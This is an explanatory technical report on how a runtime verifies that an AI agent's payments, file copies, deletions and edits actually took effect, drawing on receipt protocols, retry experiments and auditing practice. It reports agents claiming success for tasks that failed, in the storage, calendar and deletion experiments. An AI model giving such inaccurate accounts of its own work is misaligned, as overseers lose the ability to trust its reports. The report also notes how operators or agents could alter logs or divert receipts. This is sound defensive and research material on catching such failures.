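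A tool that summarises a provider's response should also pass on the original message. If it returns only "The payment went through", the runtime cannot check the provider's signature because it does not have the signed message.

### Sello: a receipt from the service to the owner

In the mechanisms above, the provider's statement goes to the runtime. If the workshop rents its agent from another company, that company runs the runtime, and the bookkeeper sees only what the company passes on. The company could alter the logs, and it would hold the key that the runtime uses to sign any receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) calls this company the operator and proposes a protocol, Sello, that doesn't require the owner to trust the operator. The service that the agent calls writes the receipt, and the owner collects it from a public log.

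The owner first creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The public key goes into the authorisation token, the signed credential that the agent presents to services. If the agent or the operator replaced the key to divert the receipts, the token's signature would no longer be valid.

For invoice 2207, the protocol would run like this:

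1. The provider checks the token's signature and takes the workshop's public key from it.
2. It carries out the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of its answer, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt with the workshop's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and labels it with a hash of the token.
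6. It submits the receipt to a public log that the token names.
7. The log adds the receipt and returns a proof that it has done so.

Later, the bookkeeper's software computes the same hash of the token and asks each log it trusts for receipts with that label. It confirms that each receipt names the log that returned it, checks the log's proof, looks up the provider's public key in a registry of services, and verifies the signature. Then it decrypts the receipt. Since the receipt contains only a hash of the request, the workshop also needs the original request to confirm that the amount was $4,800. If only the operator has a copy, the workshop may be able to prove only that some request succeeded.

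The log is a transparency log, a public list that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. A change to any entry changes the root. To prove that a receipt is in the list, the log supplies the few other hashes needed to recompute the root from the receipt, about 20 for a list of a million entries. Independent witnesses sign the root so that the log's operator can't quietly substitute a different list.

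The log also gives the workshop a second way to get the provider's answer. If the 10:02 response had been lost, the agent's request would have timed out, but the bookkeeper could still have found a receipt. The receipt's "success" would be no clearer about the stage than the response, but Sello lets services add their own fields, and a payment provider could use one to state the stage.

### What Sello costs and where it fails

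Receipts add negligible overhead for a payment provider. Each takes up 467 bytes, however large the request. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and verifying one took about 0.28 milliseconds. He ran the tests on a laptop with a simulated log inside the same program, so the figures exclude the time needed to reach a real log over the network. A service can submit receipts in the background after it has answered the agent, so this delay needn't hold up the payment.

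The protocol has much more serious limits, most of which Figuera acknowledges. An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, so the owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. Figuera calls this suppression. The bookkeeper would notice a missing receipt for invoice 2207 because she expects one, but she wouldn't notice if the agent also sent $4,800 to a stranger through a service that issues no receipts.

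A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If an action involves several services, a receipt from only one of them looks suspicious, but a payment through a single provider leaves no other receipts to compare.

A service can also replay an old event by encrypting and signing it again as if it were new. Figuera proposes counting receipts as one event if they match on the signing key, the token, the action, both hashes and the time to the nearest second. A dishonest service could get around this rule by changing the time, which it writes itself. The rule might also merge two real payments made within the same second, unless the provider's answers contained different payment numbers, which would make the hashes of those answers differ.

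If someone steals a service's signing key, the service can revoke it from a stated time. Sello then judges each receipt by when the log added it, because the thief can put any date inside a receipt but can't backdate the log. Forged receipts logged before the revocation time still pass. The owner's software may also use a copy of the registry up to 24 hours old, so the revocation can take a day to reach it.

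No service had adopted Sello when Figuera published the draft in May 2026. He doubts that any would without a reason, such as a legal requirement, a payment network that settles only transactions with receipts, or customers who will pay more for them.

At that time, an IETF working group called SCITT was already standardising signed receipts for supply chains, but none of its drafts covered agents' tool calls. Two individual proposals at the IETF did cover agents, with receipts signed by a gateway or proxy on the operator's side. Figuera's comparison table lists Sello as the only project in which the called service signs. This contradicts his description of another project, Signet, in which tool servers sign their responses with their own keys. Sello's combination of such signing with encryption to the owner and a public log may still be new.

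### A valid receipt is not a complete set

Suppose the bookkeeper searches a log for every receipt from October and gets ten, each with a valid signature and a valid proof that it is in the log. The log could still hold ten more October receipts that the search didn't return, because a proof of inclusion shows only that a particular receipt is in the log.

For an agent that pays invoices, a missing receipt can matter more than a false one. The postcondition for invoice 2207 requires exactly one payment. A valid receipt is evidence of at least one payment, but to support the claim that there was only one, the bookkeeper would need to know that no second receipt exists.

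An owner's search may fail to find a receipt because the log's operator withheld it, or for more ordinary reasons. The log may store the receipt without indexing it under the label the owner searches for. Figuera says that Rekor, the public log Sello uses for reference, may not support searches by label without extra software. The owner may also search a different log from the one the provider used.

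Figuera suggests three remedies. The log's operator could sign a statement that an answer contains every match up to a given list size, which would at least make the operator accountable for an omission. The owner could download the entire log and search it herself, which takes a lot of resources but doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Or services could send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding a receipt would require all their operators to cooperate. The first version of Sello doesn't use any of these to guarantee completeness. None of the three remedies would reveal a payment for which the provider never issued a receipt.

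### The Bangladesh Bank theft

A genuine confirmation can also reach the right computer when an attacker already has access to it. In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers that connected Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to Swift. In an affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, the FBI alleges that the hackers created and authenticated messages ordering the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer money from Bangladesh Bank's account. They tried to steal nearly $1 billion. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and a bank in Sri Lanka stopped another $20 million.

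Bangladesh Bank's Swift software normally printed each message and recorded it in a database. BAE Systems, a British security company, analysed malware that it linked to the theft and found that the malware could delete records of outgoing transfers, intercept incoming confirmations, alter account balances in the logs and manipulate the printer (Fortune, 2016). BAE worked from code that someone had uploaded from Bangladesh and had not examined the bank's own servers, according to Silicon UK's *Bangladesh Bank Attackers ‘Hacked SWIFT Software’*. The US complaint, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, also describes malware that interfered with the bank's confirmations and message database.

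On the morning of 5 February, a bank official found the printer tray empty and couldn't print the messages manually. In his complaint to the police, he said he had assumed it was a common fault (Financial Advisor). The next day his team got the messages to print and found that the New York bank had queried 46 payment orders. According to Insurance Journal (2016), he told the police that "we did not find any debit confirmation in our system" for those orders.

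Authentication did not help at either end. The orders that reached New York looked authentic because they came from Bangladesh Bank's own system, although nobody at the bank had approved them. In Dhaka, checking confirmations as they came in would not have protected the database copies from malware on the same system. Staff who looked for debits found none, even though the money was gone.

Swift described two attacks on its customers in which thieves tampered with the statements and confirmations that banks used as a second check. It found that daily statements from the bank holding the account would have revealed the false transactions in the vast majority of the frauds it investigated. Those statements help only if staff read a copy that the attackers can't access.

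The workshop can reduce the same risk by storing the provider's signed messages exactly as they arrive, where the agent can't change them, and by rechecking the signature whenever someone relies on one. If malware then changed an amount or a status, a public-key signature would no longer match, but if the provider signs with a shared secret, malware that found the secret could sign the altered message. Checking signatures can't detect a deleted message, so if the expected webhook never appears, the runtime should treat the payment as "unknown", not as unsent.

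### An authentic statement can be false

If the 10:02 response and the 10:40 webhook both pass all six checks, the workshop has good evidence that the provider reported success for pay-2207-1. But the provider's signature, like the runtime's, doesn't show that the report is true.

How much authentication helps therefore depends on how confirmations go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand messages reporting success is a forgery, and that one in a thousand of the provider's genuine success messages is false. If the runtime doesn't check signatures, about two in a thousand success messages will be wrong. A perfect signature check would remove the forgeries, leaving one in a thousand wrong. The check would help far more at a workshop that receives many fraudulent emails, and less at one whose provider has unreliable software.

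A signature makes the provider answerable for the statement. With a public-key signature on both the request and the response, the bookkeeper could show the supplier, the bank or a court that the provider had reported the $4,800 as paid. This may discourage a provider from lying, since it would be creating evidence against itself. A signature does little about honest errors, because a provider that doesn't know its record is wrong will still sign it.

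## Checking the outcome before closing or retrying

The runtime has to check the accounts themselves to determine whether the supplier has received the $4,800. After a timeout, it has to do the same to determine whether it can safely resend the payment. Both checks depend on what the runtime tests for, and on when and where it checks.

### Testing the whole effect

The easiest test, checking whether a payment exists, is too weak. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues define a postcondition as a function C(S′) that equals 1 only if the new state S′ reflects every expected effect, fully and correctly. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent records an invoice, and the postcondition requires that the row exist with the right invoice number and amount. A check for the row alone would accept a record that the service had only partly written.

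For invoice 2207, the postcondition breaks down into these tests:

| Part | Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The receiving account is the one on the approved invoice | A payment to another firm with a similar name |
| Amount | The supplier received exactly $4,800 | A payment of $480, or a fee taken out of the transfer |
| Reference | The payment carries "invoice 2207" | Last month's $4,800 counted as this month's |
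| Number | There is one such payment and no second | A duplicate |
| Time | The credit arrived by 30 October | A payment that is correct but late |

The fourth test needs a wider search than the others. If the runtime counts only payments that match on payee, amount and reference, it will miss a duplicate that lost its reference. It should find the right payment with a strict search, then list every payment the workshop has sent to that supplier since 28 October and account for each one.

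A postcondition can easily omit how many times an action should happen. Another task in the same experiment requires the agent to send a new customer exactly one welcome message, but the printed postcondition tests only the customer's status and activation time, so an agent that sent three messages would pass.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) found the same problem in agents that build models in computer-aided design software. It counts a silent failure when the agent claims completion and has produced a valid solid that the software can display, but the solid fails at least one check of the task's requirements. Enforced verification almost eliminated these failures and raised the success rate from 64.1% to 77.6%.

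The queries used to check an outcome can also return wrong results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes services that return a success code after ignoring a filter or capping a total. A provider that ignored the filter "reference = invoice 2207" would return every payment the workshop had made, and one that capped its results might hide the duplicate. The paper's remedy for count queries is to send two extra queries and check that the counts agree. The workshop could request counts of payments with the reference, payments without it and all payments, and the first two should add up to the third. A small business may find it simpler to download the whole list and filter it in the runtime's own code.

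### True, false and unknown

A verifier is a program that reads the state and tests the postcondition. It must never change anything, so that the runtime can run it as often as needed. In the design by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, it returns true, false or unknown. They allow a language model to interpret unstructured state, but model judges have been poor at recognising false success. Ordinary code is enough to check a bank's list of transactions.

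Suppose the request for $4,800 times out, and the provider's payment list then shows nothing for invoice 2207. It's tempting to call that "false". Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, show that a "not found" fits three different hidden states, and that a second request has different results in each:

| What has happened to the first request | Payments after a retry with the original key | Payments after a retry without it | Payments if the agent sends nothing |
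|---|---|---|---|
| It has ended without effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still running and will go through | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It has gone through, but the list is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They conclude that a retry is justified only if the provider guarantees that repeating the request with the same idempotency key will have no second effect, or if the evidence proves that the first request ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty list proves neither. Any other retry can turn out well only by luck.

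For a payment, the verifier should return "false" only when it finds something that contradicts the postcondition: a final "rejected" status from the provider, a debit of $480 instead of $4,800, or two debits of $4,800. It should also return the reason, because the agent may pay again after a rejection but has to ask for money back after a duplicate. If the list of transactions is empty shortly after the payment was sent, the verifier should return "unknown".

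Orzechowski and colleagues use three similar verdicts in their live storage service: Fulfilled, Violated and NotDetermined. A failed read never counts as evidence of success. "Violated" means that readable observations did not show the required state by the deadline, but the file may still arrive a few seconds later. It would therefore be dangerous to treat this verdict as permission to pay a supplier again, even though it is right for judging whether someone kept a promise.

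### Stale reads and requests still on their way

Large services keep copies of their data on several computers. A write reaches one copy first and then spreads to the others, so a read from a copy that hasn't updated yet returns the old state. Engineers call this eventual consistency. Search indexes and "sent mail" folders often lag in the same way. A strongly consistent read reflects every completed write.

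Li's sandbox included cases where the service carried out a request, the response was lost, and the agent checked the outcome before resending. Agents created duplicates in 13.4% of these cases when the check could return stale data and in 0.8% when it used a strongly consistent read.

A perfectly fresh read can still mislead, because the first request may not have arrived yet. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this for a service without idempotency keys. The argument compares two worlds:

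1. In the first world, the network has lost the request. An agent that is certain to get the invoice paid within some time T must send a second request before T runs out.
2. In the second world, the request is only delayed, and it takes effect after T has passed.
3. Until it does, every read returns the same answer in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way in both.
4. It therefore sends a second request in the second world as well, and the supplier is paid twice.

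An agent can determine whether a timed-out request took effect if the delay has a known limit. If the request can take effect no later than Δ after the agent gives up on it at time t₀, and reads lag by at most λ, then a read at t₀ + Δ + λ shows whether it did. Suppose the agent's request times out at 10:02, the provider guarantees to drop any order it has not executed within ten minutes of the timeout, and its list of orders runs up to two minutes behind. The agent can't treat an empty list as proof that the order was dropped until 10:14.

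Agents tend to underestimate how long they should wait before retrying. In Li's tests with delayed requests, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending the write, and all 123 created a duplicate. Nearly all had waited for the documented read lag, counted from the error message, without allowing for the delay in the request itself.

Li then had the runtime do the waiting. The delayed request always landed after 90 seconds in one set of runs, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

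| Policy | Done exactly once, fixed delay | Done exactly once, variable delay | Mean time per task, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with no added wait | 38% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Attach a key to every write | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

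The times are simulated, and the exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose. Waiting works very well if the limit is short and known. But few services publish a limit, and without one there is always some chance that the agent has stopped waiting too soon.

One good observation is enough to confirm that a file has arrived at a second site, and Orzechowski and colleagues accept the task at that point. Confirming that invoice 2207 was debited exactly once is harder, because a delayed copy of the request could still produce a second debit at 10:11 after a check at 10:05 finds only one. The runtime should count the matching debits again once no delayed request can still go through.

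### Choosing where to look

Agents often check and still get it wrong because they look in the wrong place or disregard what they find. In 56 runs of Orzechowski and colleagues' file-copying task without any added delay, agents falsely reported success 21 times, and 20 of those reports came after at least one read:

| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing at the target site, but it reported success anyway | 6 |
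| The successful submission of the transfer job, while the target held no data | 5 |
| A file that did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the parent folder, which it mistook for the file | 4 |
| No read at all | 1 |

The second and fourth rows have counterparts in payments. An agent might read the status of the payment order instead of the account, or see that the workshop's balance has dropped by several thousand dollars and assume the drop is the $4,800 payment. The runtime should look up the item by its identifier in the system where the effect should appear.

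For invoice 2207, where to check depends on the question. The provider's lookup by payment number is the best place to learn whether the order has ended, provided its statuses distinguish "pending" from "failed". The workshop's bank can show that one payment of $4,800 has left, but only the supplier or its bank can show that it arrived. Whether all these sources could repeat the same provider error is a separate question.

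In the same storage experiment, a program outside the agent's session then decided whether each task was complete. It read the state every three seconds until the deadline and withheld the agent's "done" until the condition held. Of 112 copying tasks, half with an added delay, the program accepted 109 as complete and explicitly left three as unverified. Later reads contradicted none of the 109, but they tested the same condition, which compared the number of bytes and not the contents, so a damaged file of the right length would have passed.

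An agent that can't check whether an action completed does better to ask someone. Li's agents duplicated 13% of writes they had no way to check, compared with 28% when they had a strongly consistent read and 31% when the read lagged. The stronger models usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew the answer, when they had no read, but relied on an empty result when they had one.

### Idempotency keys

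A key lets the agent retry with much less guesswork. The provider stores each key with the result of the request that carried it. When a second request arrives with the same key and contents, the provider returns the stored result instead of paying again. If the first request is still on its way, whichever arrives first makes the payment and the other has no effect.

When Li offered keys on every write in the sandbox, agents attached them in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second, for example by adding "-retry1".

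So the key has to stay the same across retries and differ between payments. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs as

k = hash(agent identifier, action type, payload, time bucket)

where a time bucket is a fixed interval such as an hour. This works as long as the runtime computes the key once and saves it. If the runtime restarts at 11:01 and computes the key again for a payment it sent at 10:59, it gets a new one, and the provider will treat the retry as a new order. Two real payments with identical contents within the same hour would get the same key, and the provider would make only one of them. The identifier pay-2207-1, which the runtime saved before it sent anything, avoids both problems.

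A key also prevents a second payment only within the provider's terms. The provider may keep keys for only 24 hours, as in Liu and colleagues' simulated contract, and after that a request with the same key can cause a second payment. If the first request had no key, adding one to the second request doesn't prevent a duplicate payment either.

The runtime should choose the key for a retry, not the model. Liu and colleagues told models which key the original request had carried and how the provider treated keys, then added a line with a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes, and the test covered only four synthetic tasks. Still, the runtime already has the right key on file, so there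 is no need for a model to pick it.

Developers should also check whether their software retries requests automatically. Many client libraries repeat a request after a timeout without reporting the retry to the program that called them. When Li imitated this behaviour, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### The verify-before-retry experiment

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined the verifier and the key in a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools. Their algorithm runs as follows:

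1. Send the request with key k.
2. Read the response. If it reports success, return "success". If it reports a definite failure, return "failure".
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait and run the verifier.
4. If the verifier answers "true", return "success". If it answers "unknown", go back to step 2. If it answers "false", send the request again with the same key and go back to step 2.
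5. After N rounds, return "failure".

They tested it in a simulator with the two tasks described above, activating a customer and recording an invoice. The comparison agent retried after an error without first checking the outcome. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts at three levels. At the highest level, the probability of a timeout was 35%. Each combination of task, fault level and method ran 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

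| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting, but two of the six miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Each cell has 25 runs, so 20% is five runs. Still, the direction is the same in all six rows, and the effect at high fault is too large to attribute to chance.

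The cause of the reduction is less clear. The comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the wrapper differed from it in several ways at once and was measured against deliberately bad behaviour. The paper also doesn't explain why duplicates remained in 12% of the wrapper's runs, when a service that honoured the keys should have prevented them.

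A second test separated checking from retrying, on the customer task at medium fault:

| Version | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, and never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the verifier answers "false" | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method. A retry may complete the task, but it may also duplicate it. The paper doesn't report the number of runs in this test, so the gap between the last two rows may be due to chance. For an invoice due in two days, the result is still a good reason for the agent to check for the payment and, if it finds none, ask the bookkeeper instead of retrying.

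All these runs used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Li rebuilt the wrapper and tried it with four newer models. With the wrapper, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, went from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The stronger models already check before they retry, and the wrapper can't detect a delayed request any better than they can. It probably helps mostly with weaker models and with agents that aren't instructed to be careful.

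### Checking after a reported success

Step 2 of the algorithm accepts a reported success without running the verifier, so the method handles lost confirmations but not false ones. For example, it would not catch a "succeeded" that the provider sends while its instruction to the bank is stuck in a queue.

The last step of the printed algorithm also has problems. The experiments allowed one retry (N = 1). With that setting, the loop ends right after sending the second request, and the wrapper returns "failure" without reading the response, even if the retry worked. The wrapper also returns "failure" when the outcome is "unknown". A model that receives "failure" may then start a new payment under a new key. The code behind the experiments may differ from the printed algorithm.

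A version for invoice 2207 would change the order of events:

1. Save the entry with its postcondition, key and deadline, then send the request.
2. Store the response, whatever it reports, and run the verifier in every case. The response may decide when and where to look first.
3. If the answer is "true", return "done" after the time for a late duplicate has passed.
4. If the answer is "false" because the effect is wrong, such as a second debit or a wrong amount, return "wrong effect" and send nothing more.
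5. If the answer is "false" because the request has ended without effect, send it again with the same key, as long as the provider hadn't reported success.
6. If the answer is "unknown", wait and check again. At the deadline, return "unknown" and alert the bookkeeper.

The exception in step 5 matters because a provider that has stored "succeeded" under the key pay-2207-1 will answer a repeat of that request with the same "succeeded" and still not pay. A new key would avoid this, but if the stuck instruction later goes through, the supplier will be paid twice, for a total of $9,600. The bookkeeper should ask the provider to cancel that instruction and confirm its final status before the agent pays under a new key.

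No experiment has tested this version on payments. The best evidence for checking after a reported success comes from Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*. They gave six models a simple calendar, task list and mail service, let each agent complete a task, and then changed one detail of the interface without notice. For example, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". Agents kept using the old name, and the service returned "accepted" but stored an event with no participants. When the documentation was complete, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting success.

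Agents that happened to read back what the service had stored recovered in 94 of 97 runs. Instructing agents to read the result back and correct any mismatch raised success from 46% to 91% when the documentation explained the new interface, and from 23% to 69% when it didn't, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The services were small and synthetic, and an agent can't correct a payment as freely as a calendar entry.

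In another condition, the service automatically returned the stored object after every write, and success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the wrong object was in the model's input and the agent did nothing about it. Code should therefore compare the stored object with the intended one, since showing the model the stored object doesn't ensure that it will notice a difference.

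Some runtimes check only the tool's response. *ToolGate* (2026) checks a tool's output against a postcondition before the agent may rely on it, and 6.3% of the outputs it rejected had a success code but empty or meaningless content. Any check of the response alone would miss a well-formed "succeeded" for a payment that was never sent.

### Changes that land in the wrong place

A tool can also do exactly what it reports, but to the wrong object. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi decided what the correct final version of each file was before running anything. He then expressed each edit in several formats and moved or reindented the surrounding code, as happens when a file changes after an agent reads it but before the agent edits it.

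Edits that named line numbers did worst. After the code shifted by one line, none applied correctly, and 99.1% damaged the file without an error. Edits that named a function hit the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in an unchanged file, because some files had two functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never went wrong silently. If the quoted code was not there, the edit failed with an error the agent could read.

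The new code is in the file, so a test that checks only for its presence would miss the damage. The test must also check that the rest of the file is unchanged. Similarly, a runtime that checks only whether someone received $4,800 would accept a payment to the wrong account.

The formats also suggest how to prevent such errors. "Pay the third supplier in the saved list" identifies the supplier by position, like a line number, so if someone adds a supplier above, the wrong one is paid and no error appears. A supplier's name, like a function name, still identifies the right one when the list changes. The tool call should also contain the account number from the approved invoice, and the runtime should refuse the call if that number doesn't belong to the named supplier.

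Althoubi built an editing tool on this principle. It applies an edit if the quoted code matches in only one place. Otherwise it accepts an approximate match that is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next best match, and it rejects all other edits. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to shifted or reindented code, while a more permissive tool completed 98%. Nearly all of the edits were synthetic and a model wrote only nine, so the study doesn't show how often agents make these errors in practice.

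### Outcomes that no read can establish

The checks described so far depend on the action leaving something to find. Suppose the bookkeeper has paid the supplier and now asks the agent to have the provider delete its stored copies of the invoice, which shows the supplier's bank details. The provider replies that it has deleted every copy. Finding a surviving copy would disprove this, but the agent can't confirm it by searching, because it can search only where the provider lets it.

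The claim that a file has been deleted everywhere can be partly tested. Orzechowski and colleagues also asked agents to delete a file "from everywhere", on the condition that the file's path was gone and no storage site still held any of its bytes. They had to record the file's internal identifier beforehand, because the path can't be used to look it up after deletion. In 16 of 56 runs without the outside check, the deletion was not complete by the deadline. The agents reported 12 of those 16 as complete, each time after a read. When the outside program made the decision, all 50 deletions in the test eventually met the condition. But the program could inspect every site in the system, which a provider's customer normally can't, and it did not look for backups or copies made earlier.

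In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint over a false claim of this kind. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. The commission alleged that until at least October 2019 the company had instead kept them all indefinitely. A user who checked would probably have found a closed account, just as after a real deletion.

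Everalbum settled, so no court tested the allegations. The order required it to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A search for the original files would not have found the models. The company also had to confirm the deletions in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The regulator therefore still relied on a statement, but lying in it carried a much heavier penalty than lying in an ordinary confirmation.

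An agent with such a task should split the postcondition into the part it can check and the part it can't. If the runtime finds that the invoice is no longer reachable through the workshop's own account, it can mark that part "true". For the rest, it should record the provider's exact words and the date, and leave the status at "unknown". The agent can accurately tell the bookkeeper that the provider states it has deleted all copies, but not that all copies are gone.

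Sometimes the workshop can avoid relying on the provider's claim that it deleted a file. If the workshop encrypts the file before uploading it and keeps the only key, it can later destroy the key to make every encrypted copy unreadable. The workshop must still make sure that no copy of the key survives, but that is easier to control than the provider's backups. This method doesn't work for data that the provider has to read, such as the account number it needs to pay the supplier.

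## Judging whether two sources are independent

By the end of 28 October the workshop may have four pieces of evidence about invoice 2207: the provider's 10:02 response, the 10:40 webhook, the payment's status page on the provider's website, and the workshop's own bank statement. If one mistake could have produced all four, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. Two sources are independent to the degree that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely.

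### Four questions

Four questions cover most of the ways in which two sources can go wrong together.

- Do they share a database? One wrong entry would then make both wrong.
- Do they share a signing key? A thief who has the key can forge both.
- Do they share a path to the agent? Malware or a fault on that path can change both.
- Do they share an interest in the answer? Whoever has a reason to misstate one has a reason to misstate the other.

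The table compares the other three sources with the provider's response.

| Source | Database | Signing key | Path to the agent | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status page | Same | Usually the same certificate | Same if the runtime fetches the page, different if the bookkeeper opens it on her phone | Same |
| Webhook | Usually the same | Often a separate secret, but the provider holds it too | Arrives at a different address, then passes through the same runtime | Same |
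| Bank statement | The bank's own ledger | The bank's | Separate if the workshop gets it from the bank | The bank gains nothing by making the provider look good |

The status page and the webhook mostly repeat the response. They are useful if the response got lost, or if someone forged one message and not the others. But if the provider has recorded a payment that it never made, all three will contain the same error, while the bank statement will show no debit.

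How the workshop obtains the bank statement also matters. Some accounting software books a payment as soon as the provider's webhook arrives, and a bookkeeper could easily mistake that entry, which only repeats the webhook, for a bank transaction. A list of bank transactions on the provider's own dashboard also comes from the provider, so it isn't an independent source either.

Even a real bank statement is not fully independent of the provider's records, because the bank acts on the provider's instruction. If the order contained the wrong account number, the provider and the bank will both correctly record $4,800 going to the wrong account. Only the approved invoice or the supplier can expose that error. Using one model to interpret both sources causes a similar problem, because a model that takes "accepted" to mean "paid" in one source may do the same in the other. Adding a second agent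 to check the first does not necessarily help, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems.

### What a second "done" is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after some evidence for it has come in, shows how much independence matters. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose 95% of payments like this one complete. The provider reports "done" for 99% of the completed payments and for 20% of the others. The probability that a payment reported as done was not done is then

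P(not done | "done") = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0100 / 0.9505 = 1.05%

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 payments, of which 9,500 complete and 500 don't. It reports "done" for 9,405 of the completed payments and 100 of the others, so 100 of its 9,505 "done" reports are false.

Suppose a second source with the same error rates also reports "done". If it is independent of the first, then among the payments the first source reported as done, it will report "done" for 9,311 of the 9,405 completed ones and only 20 of the 100 uncompleted ones. The chance that the payment was not completed is now 20 in 9,331, or 0.21%.

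If the second source always copies the first, it repeats all 100 mistakes and the chance stays at 1.05%. For cases in between, let c be the probability that the second source copies the first, and assume it otherwise makes its own errors at the usual rates. When the first source reports "done", the second also reports "done" with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.20 if the payment did not complete, and c + (1 − c) × 0.99 if it did.

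| How often the second source copies the first | Chance that the action was not done after two reports of "done" |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.21% |
| 10% of the time | 0.30% |
| Half the time | 0.64% |
| 90% of the time | 0.97% |
| Always | 1.05% |

A source that copies half the time removes 40 of the 100 false reports, half as many as an independent source. One that copies 90% of the time removes only eight. The workshop won't know c, but the four questions are a rough way of guessing whether it is nearer zero or one.

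Repeated checks with the same provider can reduce the chance of error only so far. Suppose half of the 100 false reports come from a fault that affects every system the provider runs. The workshop could query the status page, the webhook log and the support desk, get "done" from each, and still miss those 50. The chance of error can't fall much below 0.5% until someone checks a source outside the provider.

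The quality of the second source also matters. Suppose a debit appears on the bank statement for 99% of completed payments and 2% of uncompleted ones, such as payments that left the account but were refused by the supplier's bank. If the statement is independent of the provider's report, a debit would appear for two of the 100 false reports, and the chance of error would fall to about 0.02%. Errors in the order itself would raise this figure because they would affect both sources. How low the chance of error must be before the agent closes the action depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

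### How auditors question a third party

Financial auditors face the same problem. When a company claims to have money in a bank, the auditor has to check this without relying on the company. In an audit confirmation, the auditor writes to the bank and asks. For invoice 2207, the provider corresponds to the company, since it makes the claim, and the runtime or the bookkeeper corresponds to the auditor.

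In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on confirmations, *AS 2310*, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505. New Zealand's edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505*, repeats the general principles that evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company and when the auditor gets it directly.

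Both standards require the auditor to keep control of the request. Under AS 2310, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request directly to the third party, and receives the reply directly from them. If the third party replies to the company instead, the auditor must ask them to resend the reply to the auditor. If they don't, or if they answer only by word of mouth, the auditor treats them as not having replied. So if the provider forwards a letter from the supplier's bank confirming the credit, the bookkeeper should ask the supplier to get the confirmation from its bank.

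The PCAOB also lists signs that someone may have intercepted a reply. The reply may come from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to, fail to identify the sender, or contain nothing that links it to the auditor's request. Checking for these signs is similar to the runtime's checks on a webhook's issuer and binding.

The wording of the question can also affect independence. A request may state a balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB says that a blank form may give more reliable evidence, though fewer people may answer because it takes more work. A supplier's clerk can easily say yes to "Please confirm that you received $4,800 for invoice 2207" without looking at the account. She has to look to answer "What have you received from us since 28 October, and for which invoices?", and her answer would also reveal a duplicate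 payment.

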